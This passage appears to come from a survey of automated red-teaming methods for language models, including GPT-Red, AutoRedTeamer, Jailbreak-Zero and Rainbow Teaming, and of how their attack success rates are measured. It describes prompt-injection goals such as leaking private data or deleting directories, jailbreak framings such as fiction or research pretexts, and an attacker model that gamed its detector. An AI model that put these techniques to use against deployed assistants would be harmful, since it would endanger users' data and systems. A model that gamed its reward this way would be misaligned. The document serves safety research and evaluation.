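On some held-out goals, every attacker model scored zero, trained or not, because the generated instructions were flawed. For one goal, the detector looked for an image link that would leak personal data. The instructions did not make clear that the target model had to produce an image link, so the attacker model pursued something similar and the detector never found a match. Here the goal had changed before the attacker model received it, whereas in the OpenAI experiment the attacker model strayed from the goal it was given. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that people need to check the descriptions of new goals carefully, which offsets some of the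 labour that the generator saves.

The results are reported separately for each goal, so readers can see which goals had an attack success rate of zero. An average would have hidden those zeros in a lower overall rate, and a reader might have concluded that the target models were robust.

Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker model had begun to specialise in the training goals. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best trained models. Adding a reward for diversity improved both diversity and success on held-out goals in one configuration, but made training fail in another.

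In earlier trials with a single goal, the researchers used a garak detector as the reward. The malware detector checked only whether the response contained code, and the attacker model learned to ask for a vaguely described script. The researchers saw no significant cheating of this kind when they trained on many goals with the generated rubrics. This is some evidence for per-goal criteria, at least when meeting the criterion is the only way to earn the reward.

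### GPT-Red

Qwen3-8B is a small model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt at the same thing, in which OpenAI's researchers built an attacker model from GPT-5.5. They trained it with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model takes, and they call this the largest documented training run for safety. Most of the work concerned prompt injection.

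GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker model and several defender models train at the same time. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The software picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, for instance one search result or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal that suits the task.
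3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts and submits a final version.
4. If the submission breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider could not reach, GPT-Red earns nothing.
5. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the inserted text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task.
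6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. This reduces the repetition that reinforcement learning otherwise causes, but it isn't enough by itself, because in early trials with a single defender the attacker model still tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that had different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version had developed against one of nine models and replayed them against the other eight, where they often failed.

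To get enough variety, the researchers converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. The goals depend on the task and the available tools, and include leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. In prompt injection, GPT-Red succeeds only if it achieves the goal it was given, and it earns no reward for making the defender misbehave in some other way. For requests that break OpenAI's content policy, a rubric scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer for that violation. Both designs make the shortcut that the averaged reward allowed in 2024 harder to use.

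### Unfamiliar goals, against people

To test whether GPT-Red could handle new goals, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. For each scenario, the organisers had fixed the user's task, the place for the inserted text and the harmful action, and participants knew which action they had to cause. In one scenario, they had to make an email-sorting assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

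According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the research, the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

This is strong evidence that the skill carries over to unfamiliar goals, but the size of the lead over people is less certain. The announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side, and the human success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Across all 13 models, the competition's 8,648 successes make up 3% of the 271,588 attempts, but 13% of the 67,634 attacks that participants chose to submit for judging. OpenAI's figure for humans is also 13%, though the match may be a coincidence because that figure covers only GPT-5.1.

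Access to the target model also matters. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target model, as GPT-Red can. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans may therefore come from repeated access rather than its training, although GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 under the same conditions.

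Two other tests support this. In the first, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attempted ten new data-theft tasks against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which was running on GPT-5.4 mini. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. In the second, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals, including cancelling another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real system.

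The competition's goals were new to GPT-Red but of the same type as its training goals. In both cases, an outsider's text makes an agent take an unwanted action with its tools. This is a smaller change than the one from insults to malware in the NVIDIA experiment. Wallace and colleagues also report less training on content-policy violations, attacks that unfold over several turns and attacks that use images. GPT-Red's 84% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on most of HarmBench's goals.

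### The target model and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. This rate is an average over attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios, so the drop is smaller than it looks. A low rate was also easier to reach because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same model that tested it.

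The researchers made a harder test by holding back some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, one dataset from each domain (such as web search), and all of the agentic coding domain. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each set, and 89% in the best case. So the defence, like the attack, partly carries over to unfamiliar material.

### GPT-Red still receives its goals

In all of these tests, GPT-Red looked for ways to achieve goals it had not chosen itself. The training software supplied a goal for each task, the competition's organisers fixed the harmful actions, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the three goals for the vending machine. GPT-Red is a very capable search over wordings, like PAIR and TAP, but with more room to plan and experiment.

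Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that, compared with a human red-teamer, the model is very good at finding exactly what will work and extremely persistent in refining an attack it has discovered. GPT-Red also found a new way to reach goals it already had, using a type of attack that the team had not seen before, although other researchers discovered it independently.

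Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. The competition could not measure any such advantage because it gave every participant a scenario and a goal, so nobody could score by noticing a harm the organisers had left out.

A goal generator could in principle supply GPT-Red with new goals, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote thousands for prompt injection in 2024. But the generators that Beutel and colleagues used also needed starting material, which was two examples in a prompt for one and conversations that people had already had for the other. Human testers can sometimes start with less. OpenAI reports that some of its campaigns with outside red-teamers explore areas that no policy clearly covers, and that it then decides whether it needs a new policy.

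## Can red-teaming start from a risk category or a policy instead of a goal?

Developers usually have something broader than a list of goals, such as the name of a risk category or a written policy. AutoRedTeamer (2025) can start from a category name, and Jailbreak-Zero (January 2026) can start from a policy. The starting material influences the goals a generator writes. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue that starting instructions limit how much the resulting prompts differ in meaning, and their system works without any.

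Hu and colleagues, who built Jailbreak-Zero at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish example-based from policy-based evaluation. They differ in what the judge $J$ compares with $M(t)$, the target model's response to a test case $t$:

$$\text{example-based: } J\big(M(t),\,b\big)\qquad\qquad \text{policy-based: } J\big(M(t),\,p\big)$$

Here $b$ is one attack goal, such as a particular phishing email, and $p$ is a policy that defines a whole class of forbidden responses. For example, a policy against violent crime forbids helping with a kidnapping or a murder. The attacker model can therefore choose its own goal, as long as the response breaks the policy.

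Starting from a risk category or a policy is close to what Perez and colleagues did in 2022, when they counted any offensive reply as a failure. It has the same problem, because an attacker model that can choose its goal may find one that works and repeat it.

### How AutoRedTeamer turns a category into test cases

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, describe a system that can work from two words such as "hate speech". An open language model, Mixtral-8x22B, performs most of the steps:

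1. It breaks the category into components. For hate speech, these include attacks on demographic groups, coded language and discriminatory narratives. It then imagines settings where each could occur, from social media to academic writing.
2. It writes test cases for these scenarios. Each one has a description, the outcome to expect if the target model fails, and the input itself.
3. It picks an attack from a library, for instance one that turns the request into a role-play, and applies it to the test case. A memory of earlier attempts helps it choose.
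4. The target model responds, and an evaluator scores the response against the scenarios from step 1.
5. A relevance check looks for test cases that have left the category.

If a test case fails but is still relevant, the generator varies its wording and structure. If it no longer fits the category or keeps failing, the generator writes a new one modelled on test cases that have worked.

TAP deletes any prompt that stops asking for the original information. AutoRedTeamer's relevance check is looser, so it can keep a prompt that shifts from one kind of hate speech to another. The system can therefore reach goals that nobody wrote down.

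However, replacing the goals that failed can inflate the ASR. Suppose attacks succeed on four of ten initial goals. If the generator replaces the other six with variations on those four, the ASR could reach 100%, even though the target model resisted most of the original goals. A high final ASR may therefore mean that the system has concentrated on the model's weak points. That concentration helps find faults, but it makes the ASR a misleading estimate of how safe the model is across the category.

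People also still supply some of the starting material. The instructions for writing test cases have a place for the user's own examples, which show the format and may be about a different subject.

### From 0.21 to 0.90 on 314 categories

Zhou and colleagues gave AutoRedTeamer the names of all 314 narrow categories in the AIR 2024 taxonomy. They compared its test cases with AIR-Bench's prompts, which people had curated for the same categories, and scored both with AIR-Bench's judge. Against Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate per test case was 0.90 with AutoRedTeamer's test cases and 0.21 with AIR-Bench's prompts. This shows that a system can find failures across a wide taxonomy without anyone writing goals for each category.

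The comparison with AIR-Bench doesn't show that AutoRedTeamer's generated goals were better than the human ones, because the attacks differed too. AIR-Bench's prompts stay the same for every target model, while AutoRedTeamer revised its test cases for up to 20 rounds, and its attack success rate rose with the number of rounds. Zhou and colleagues did not put AIR-Bench's prompts through the same process, which would have separated the effect of the goals from that of the attacks.

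The experiments on HarmBench ran without the generator, on 240 of the benchmark's standard and contextual goals, so they give some idea of how much the attacks alone can do. Against GPT-4o, the system had an ASR of 69%. This fell to 43% without the memory and to 12% with attacks chosen at random. The goals were the same each time, so the 57-point difference came from the choice of attacks. The rise in the 314-category test was 69 points. The two tests had different target models and judges, and the category test left out attacks that encode the request, but stronger attacks could plausibly explain most of the rise.

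AutoRedTeamer also performed well on the full HarmBench benchmark. Its ASR against Llama-3.1-70B was 82%, compared with 67% for the next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet its ASR was 28%, twice that of any other method in the comparison. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o (76%), but it needed about 60,000 queries to prepare its attacks, while AutoRedTeamer needed 82 queries.

HarmBench also influences which attacks the system can use. AutoRedTeamer started with four human-devised attacks. A second part of the system searches recent research papers for more, writes the code for each promising one and tests it on part of HarmBench. An attack enters the library only if its ASR on that test is above 30%. Otherwise, the system revises the code. An attack that works well only on harms missing from HarmBench, such as automated decisions about people, would probably never be added.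 So although the system can test all 314 categories, it selects new attacks using a benchmark that covers 12 of the taxonomy's 45 broader categories.

Zhou and colleagues later presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, with the same main claims, including that the system "matches the diversity of human-curated benchmarks". The evidence is a plot of vectors that represent the meaning of successful test cases from three randomly chosen categories. The points for AutoRedTeamer spread about as widely as those for AIR-Bench, and much more widely than those for PAIR, which started from the same generated prompts.

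Three categories are a small sample for a claim about 314, and judging the spread by eye is subjective. PAIR is also easy to beat on variety, since it keeps to the goal it receives. A bigger problem is that the vectors mix what a prompt asks for with how it asks. AutoRedTeamer's attacks include rewriting a request in a dialect, in technical jargon or as a scene from history, which would spread the points out even if every prompt asked for the same harmful thing. Beutel and colleagues removed the topic from their vectors to measure style, but a comparison of what the prompts ask for would have had to remove the style instead.

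### Three measures for an open set of goals

A policy has no fixed number of goals from which to calculate a success rate, and the attacker model could raise a simple count of successes by repeating one attack with small changes. Hu and colleagues therefore use three measures, which they apply to the 14 policies of the Llama Guard classifier, including those on violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate and false information about elections.

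The first measure is coverage. If $P$ is the number of policies, $L$ the number of languages, and $x_{p,l}$ the number of unique successful prompts for policy $p$ in language $l$, then

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\big[x_{p,l}>N\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Hu and colleagues allow 10,000 attempts and set $N$ to 1,000, so a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of the attempts produce a unique success. A prompt is unique if its overlap in pairs of neighbouring words with every earlier success is below one third. In the experiments, they made 20,000 attempts per policy, only in English, and kept the 10% threshold. This raises the number of successes a policy needs to more than 2,000.

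Coverage in this sense is the share of policies that the attacker model can break often, not how much of each policy the test has explored. A policy with 1,900 successes in 20,000 attempts counts as not covered, although a malicious user needs only one success. A policy counts as covered even if every success involves the same crime, because a new story around the same request can easily change enough words for the attacks to count as different.

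The second measure, diversity, partly corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{Diversity}=\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L}n_{p,l}$$

Here $n_{p,l}$ is the number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy and language, or among all of them if there are fewer. To count topics, the software turns each prompt into a vector and groups vectors that lie close together, so the number depends on how close they have to be. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of their attacker model at several settings, and the version trained for diversity had more topics at each one.

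Fidelity, the third measure, indicates how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It uses perplexity, which is high when a language model $\pi$ finds a text hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\pi(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_p}$$

The $x_k$ are the tokens of the text, and $K$ is the number of predictions. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on real user prompts $\mathcal{D}$ from the ShareGPT dataset. $\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the perplexity of those prompts, and $\mathrm{PPL}_p$ is the perplexity of the prompts generated for policy $p$. If the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of the real ones, the fidelity is 0.5. But most of those users presumably had ordinary requests, so a high score may not mean that a prompt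 resembles what a malicious user would write.

Hu and colleagues suggest favouring the coverage measure for discovering risks, diversity for producing safety training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will fail with real users.

### Sampling many proposals, then training on the successes

Jailbreak-Zero generates a very large number of prompts at once and keeps the ones that work, whereas PAIR and TAP improve a few prompts over several rounds. In its basic, zero-shot form, Jailbreak-Zero uses an attacker model with no special training. The model receives a policy's name and definition, along with instructions to think about ways around the target model's safeguards, summarise a strategy and write a prompt. The instructions contain no suggested strategies.

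For the policy experiments, the attacker model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and the main target was Llama 3.1 8B. The target answered each proposal five times, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. A proposal counted as a success only if all five answers were unsafe. This is much stricter than most published definitions of success. A prompt that works half the time would pass only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$). Testing all 14 policies took 280,000 proposals and 1.4 million responses, but nobody had to write any goals.

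The zero-shot attacker model covered nine of the 14 policies (64.3%), with an average attack success rate of 21.1% per proposal. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. In each pair, one proposal had drawn five unsafe answers and the other three or fewer.

Hu and colleagues used only the nine covered policies for this training and kept the other five to test whether it would transfer. The ASR rose two- to fourfold on both groups. Four of the five unseen policies crossed the 10% threshold, so coverage rose to 13 of 14, or 92.9%. With more than 3,000 training examples per policy, results on the unseen policies got worse, apparently because the attacker model had specialised in the training policies, so they settled on 2,000.

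The five unseen policies were a demanding test because they were the hardest for the untrained attacker model. However, a low starting rate makes a large multiple easier to achieve, and a rise from 3% to 12% would be enough for a policy to count as covered. The target model and the judge also stayed the same, so the attacker model may mainly have learned how to get past Llama 3.1 8B, which would help with any policy, without getting better at generating ideas for harms.

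### What more successes cost in variety

The training also made the attacks slightly less varied. The table shows five versions of the attacker model, with diversity measured as the average number of topics per policy.

| Version | Policies covered | Average ASR per proposal | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Zero-shot, with requests for new topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
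| Fine-tuned on a uniform sample of successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned, similar examples removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned, similar examples removed, fidelity examples added | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

In half of the second version's attempts, the software showed the attacker model one of its earlier successes and asked for a different topic. This produced more topics but fewer successes. Removing similar examples from the training data worked much better. The software started with 5,000 examples per policy and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar until 2,000 were left. The resulting attacker model found nearly twice as many topics as the one trained on a uniform sample, while covering only one fewer policy and scoring about four percentage points lower on ASR.

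The last version also trained on pairs of successful prompts in which the preferred one was closer to real user prompts. It did better than the zero-shot version on all four measures. Hu and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning no measure could improve without another getting worse, but they tested only a handful of settings, which isn't enough to establish that nothing better is possible.

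Part of the rise in topics may also come from how they are counted. The measure uses up to 1,000 successes per policy, and the zero-shot version may have found fewer than that for the policies where it succeeded least. More successes would give more topics even if the range of attacks the attacker model generates had not changed.

Hu and colleagues also tested training the target model to refuse the prompts that the attacker model had found. After two rounds, the zero-shot ASR fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. When the attacker model was fine-tuned again after each round, its ASR fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and it still found 306 topics per policy. The attacker model could move on to new prompts, and most of the target's weakness remained. On a fixed list, a model can seem almost completely repaired after such training, as R2D2 did against GCG.

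### A near-perfect score on HarmBench

Jailbreak-Zero can also take a single goal instead of a policy, so Hu and colleagues could test it on HarmBench's 200 standard goals. It achieved 99.5% of them against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each goal, Gemma 3 wrote 1,000 proposals, and two small open models answered each one five times. Jailbreak-Zero then sent the target the 30 proposals that had worked best on the small models. A goal counted as achieved if at least one of the 30 succeeded.

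The large number of attempts raises these rates but doesn't fully explain them. When Hu and colleagues gave PAIR the same attacker model and number of queries as Jailbreak-Zero, PAIR achieved 28.0% of the goals against Claude 3.5, while Jailbreak-Zero achieved 92.0%.

The near-ceiling scores against these two models from 2024 don't measure how well the method finds goals, because HarmBench supplied the goals and the policies were not used. A method much better at discovering unlisted harms could not score noticeably higher.

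The ceiling also depends on the target model. The same method achieved 87.5% of the goals against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 56.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against GPT-5 it achieved 14.0% or 23.0%, depending on how much the model reasoned before answering. At a higher reasoning setting it achieved none, but OpenAI's interface rejected most of the prompts with an error message, so Hu and colleagues suspect a filter outside the model. HarmBench could therefore still show differences among models released in 2025, though no longer for GPT-4o.

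The two kinds of evaluation can produce very different results for similar models. On HarmBench, Jailbreak-Zero achieved 100% of the goals against Llama 3 8B. On the policies, its average zero-shot attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 21.1%. Much of the gap comes from how success is counted, because HarmBench goals count as achieved if any of 30 prompts succeeds, while a policy prompt counts only if it succeeds in all five attempts.

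### A list of policies is also fixed

Moving from goals to policies gives the attacker model more freedom, but someone still has to write the policies. A harm that no policy covers won't count, however many prompts the attacker model writes. The 14 Llama Guard policies are also narrower than HarmBench's list on misinformation, which has its own category in HarmBench. The policies prohibit false statements that damage a living person's reputation and false information about how elections work, but none covers misinformation in general. An invented news report about the cause of a wildfire would probably break none of them.

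The wording of a policy also affects what a test finds. Llama Guard's definition of hate lists characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sex, but not age or occupation. Zeng and colleagues found that many models were much more willing to attack people for their occupation than for their age. A test based on Llama Guard's definition would probably miss that weakness, because the definition doesn't direct the attacker model to try for occupation-based hate or give the judge a clear rule for counting it.

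AutoRedTeamer's 314 categories reduce this problem because they divide hate speech more finely, so the attacker model has to try each narrow category instead of choosing what to try within a broad policy. A list this long takes more work to write, and it is still limited to risks that governments or companies have named.

Red-teaming from a policy can also count too many responses as successful attacks. HarmBench excludes requests that people often make for good reasons, but a policy has no such filter. One of Llama Guard's policies prohibits specialised financial, medical or legal advice. The attacker model is instructed to aim for harmful responses, but the judge could still count a sensible answer to an ordinary medical question as a success. Whether such an answer is a failure depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

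### The attacker model and the judge share their definitions

In the policy experiments, the attacker model's prompt contained the same definitions that Llama Guard uses to classify responses. This keeps the test consistent, since the attacker model tries to elicit the same content that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. It also means that any gap in the definitions affects both models, as the example of occupation shows.

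Llama Guard was also used both to select proposals for the training data and to measure the result. If it tends to flag a certain kind of harmless response, fine-tuning will teach the attacker model to elicit more of those responses, and the ASR will rise even though the attacker has found no new failures. HarmBench prohibits using its main judge during an attack for this reason. AutoRedTeamer is less exposed to this problem because its own evaluator guided the search, while AIR-Bench's judge measured success in the category test.

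Requiring five unsafe answers protects against random mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers (the rate that Chao and colleagues measured for an earlier Llama Guard) and its mistakes were independent, it would flag all five harmless answers to a prompt about twice in a million cases. But mistakes on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent. If a prompt asks for a villain's monologue and the judge mistakes one harmless monologue for a threat, it will probably make the same mistake with the other four. Having people or a second judge check a sample of the verdicts would show how often this happens.

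### The attacker model's habits

Even with a good policy and a perfect judge, the test can only include goals that the attacker model proposes. If a goal comes up once in 100,000 proposals on average, there is about an 82% chance that 20,000 proposals will miss it. More sampling would help in that case, but not if the attacker model never proposes the goal.

The examples that Hu and colleagues published suggest that Gemma 3 tends to repeat certain approaches. The examples describe nine strategies across three policies, and all nine give the request a pretext, such as fiction, history or academic research. The six examples for violent crime involve killings, political violence, and taking or sabotaging something by force. None involves kidnapping, child abuse or cruelty to animals, which the policy also lists. Six examples chosen as illustrations can't show what the other proposals contained,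 but a count of successes for each part of the policy would.

The choice of attacker model also affects how often the attacks work. On HarmBench, replacing Gemma 3 with Vicuna 13B, an older open model, lowered the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 from 96.0% to 30.5%. Replacing the researchers' instructions with PAIR's made almost no difference. Whether a policy looks safe may therefore depend on the attacker model used to test it.

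Giving the attacker model a role can change these habits. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave the model that rewrites prompts the persona of a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. The improvements were largest with expert personas that the software generated during the run. Such a persona can bring out ideas that the model would rarely produce by default, but they still come from the same model.

Policy-based testing can in principle find faults that only one model has, because the attacker model learns from the target's own failures. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, however, prompts found with one of five open models worked on another 61% to 89% of the time. The method evidently found many faults that the models shared, perhaps because one attacker model wrote all the prompts.

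### Amending a policy

Policies are much easier to change than hundreds of goals, which is the best reply to the objection that they are a fixed list. When a developer adds a rule, someone writes a paragraph describing it, and the attacker model produces the test cases. Jailbreak-Zero uses 20,000 proposals and 100,000 responses for a new policy, and software can generate all of them. Its results on the five unseen policies suggest that the attacker model may not need further training.

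Starting from a policy saves little time for a single rule, since writing 20 goals by hand might take only five hours. It saves much more when a company revises its whole policy or wants thousands of test cases. Policies also go out of date more slowly than goals. A rule against false election information still applies when one administration replaces another, and a newer attacker model can write prompts about the new one.

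But a classifier built around 14 definitions may not apply the new rule reliably as a fifteenth, so the developer would have to test it on labelled responses or switch to a different judge. The rule also needs clear wording. Padmakumar and colleagues found that unclear descriptions of new goals led their attacker models to pursue the wrong thing, and a vague policy could have the same effect on thousands of prompts.

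Someone also has to notice that a rule is missing. Incident reports are one source of harms that doesn't depend on existing policies. *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes a generator that writes test prompts from older red-teaming prompts and from reports in the AIAAIC repository, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused problems. The generator is instructed to write new prompts about the same or related harms. This could add harms that policy writers overlooked, but only after they have occurred and been reported in the repository.

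## Can a search algorithm find harms that nobody listed?

Several research groups have tried search algorithms that reward variety as well as success, hoping to find unlisted harms before they turn up in incident reports. Whether these algorithms find new harms depends on how they measure variety.

### Rainbow Teaming

An ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution. A quality-diversity search sorts possible solutions into kinds and looks for the best one of each kind. If $d(x)$ is the kind that prompt $x$ belongs to and $f(x)$ is how well it works, the search wants

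$$x_z=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)\qquad\text{for every kind } z$$

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this idea to the red-teaming of language models. Their kinds are the cells of a grid, with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, along the other. Each cell holds one prompt. A language model writes the first prompts from the category names, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

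1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A second language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new category and then to fit the new style. A role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelt one about fraud.
3. The software discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one. About 24% of prompts fail this check.
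4. The target model answers, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one harm may need only small changes to work for another. Two simpler versions did worse against Llama 2 7B Chat. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other changed prompts only within their own cells.

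After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged which prompts worked. All four target models are long out of date.

The algorithm chooses a cell before the mutator writes a prompt for it, and never checks that the finished prompt belongs there. Its judge only compares which response is more unsafe, so a prompt could drift to another harm and still keep its cell, much as OpenAI's 2024 attacker model drifted from its goals. But Samvelyan and colleagues also measured success with Llama Guard, counting a response only if it violated the cell's category, and the success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 95%. So prompts seem to have stayed in their categories.

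### What a full grid contains

Suppose that all 100 cells hold a prompt that works. The share of filled cells is 100%, but the grid still contains only ten risk categories, because someone wrote ten names. Within each category, the ten prompts could ask for ten different things, or they could ask for one thing in ten styles. With $C$ categories that don't overlap and $S$ styles, the number $G$ of distinct attack goals in a full grid can be anywhere in the range

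$$C\le G\le C\times S$$

which here means from 10 to 100. Ten more attack styles would double the grid to 200 cells without adding a category.

Real categories overlap, so a full grid can contain fewer ideas than it has rows, and the lower limit is too high. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the check in step 3, the attack success rate rose to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the algorithm was reusing the same effective prompts in many cells.

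Filling a category is also much easier than achieving a particular goal. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their method on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, with 1,000 prompts and four responses to each. Under the benchmark's own judge, eight prompts worked and achieved seven goals. Under Llama Guard, 66 prompts worked and achieved 41 goals. These results beat PAIR's, which were at most four goals under the first judge and 11 under the second, but they are far below 92%. In the grid, any kind of fraud can fill a fraud cell, including whichever kind the target model helps with most readily, so a success there is little evidence about the other kinds.

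Narrower categories would reduce this problem. The original run used 20 rounds per cell, so a grid of AIR 2024's 314 categories and ten styles would need 62,800 rounds at the same rate. Software can run that many rounds, but people would still have to name the 314 categories. People also wrote examples by hand for each of the ten attack styles. Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed categories as the first limitation of their method and leave discovering new ones automatically to future work. Rawat and colleagues make the same criticism.

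The prompts do make useful training data. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids and trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. The success rate on the other three fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the search again on the trained model, the success rate rose to 39%. All of these grids had the same ten categories, but PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench also fell, from 14% to zero, which is some evidence that the training had a wider effect.

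### Grids since 2024

Several later methods keep a fixed grid but change how they fill it. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train several attacker models that specialise in different parts of the grid. They reward an attacker for producing the category and style it was asked for, because they argue that a large distance between two prompts' vectors doesn't guarantee a different harm or strategy. This is a sensible objection to most measures of diversity. But their risk categories are the 14 that Llama Guard uses, so the 27.6% improvement they report is in coverage of those categories and a set list of styles.

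*T-MAP* (2026) applies the same kind of search to agents with tools. Its grid crosses eight risk categories, including property loss, data leakage and physical harm, with eight attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by attack strategy and encoding, so neither axis describes the harm. The paper suggests that later versions could take their harmful requests from HarmBench, but the search would then depend on a fixed list again.

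*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a search that learns its own axes, because its algorithm has no grid. The algorithm sorts prompts into groups, called species, according to how compatible their texts are, and nobody has to name the groups beforehand. It uses the links between prompts to choose which ones to combine into new prompts. A new species is weak evidence of a new harm, however, because grouping prompts by their text could separate two wordings of one request or put together different requests that share a style.

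Grids used outside red-teaming can also be mistaken for the full space they represent. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a grid of five kinds of edit by five sizes of edit to attack models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. It acknowledges that such a grid "does not constitute a cover of natural-language trace space". A red-teaming grid of eight harms by eight styles likewise does not cover all possible attacks. None of these methods adds a risk category while it runs.

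### Rewarding prompts for being new

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, do without categories. They train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues did, but add a reward for prompts unlike the earlier ones. Leaving out two terms that keep the prompts readable and the attacker model's choices random, the reward for a prompt $x$ that draws a response $y$ is

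$$R(y)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is a classifier's score for how toxic the response is. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls when the prompt shares runs of words with earlier prompts, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls when its vector is close to theirs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much novelty counts.

The method found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, according to the classifier. Llama 2's developers had measured a toxicity rate of 0% for the model on a fixed set of prompts. The attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, was much smaller than its target.

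The published examples are much less so. In one, the attacker model asks for the best time the target has ever had playing college football, and the target replies that college football is "not a real or possible activity". In another, the target insists that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The classifier gave these replies a 51% and an 85% probability of being toxic. Both read like confused refusals, and if many of the 196 are similar, the count mostly reflects the classifier's mistakes.

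But denying that college football exists is still a fault, and hardly anyone would have listed it as a harm. In a sense, the search did find something unlisted, but by accident. It recorded the fault as toxicity, and someone had to read the reply to see what had gone wrong.

Novel wording is also a poor guide to novel harm. As with AutoRedTeamer's rewrites, the same request in a new style can look like a new attack, and here it would receive a reward each time. Conversely, a request to impersonate a doctor may differ by only one word from a request to impersonate a bank, so it would receive very little reward even though it could lead to a quite different harm.

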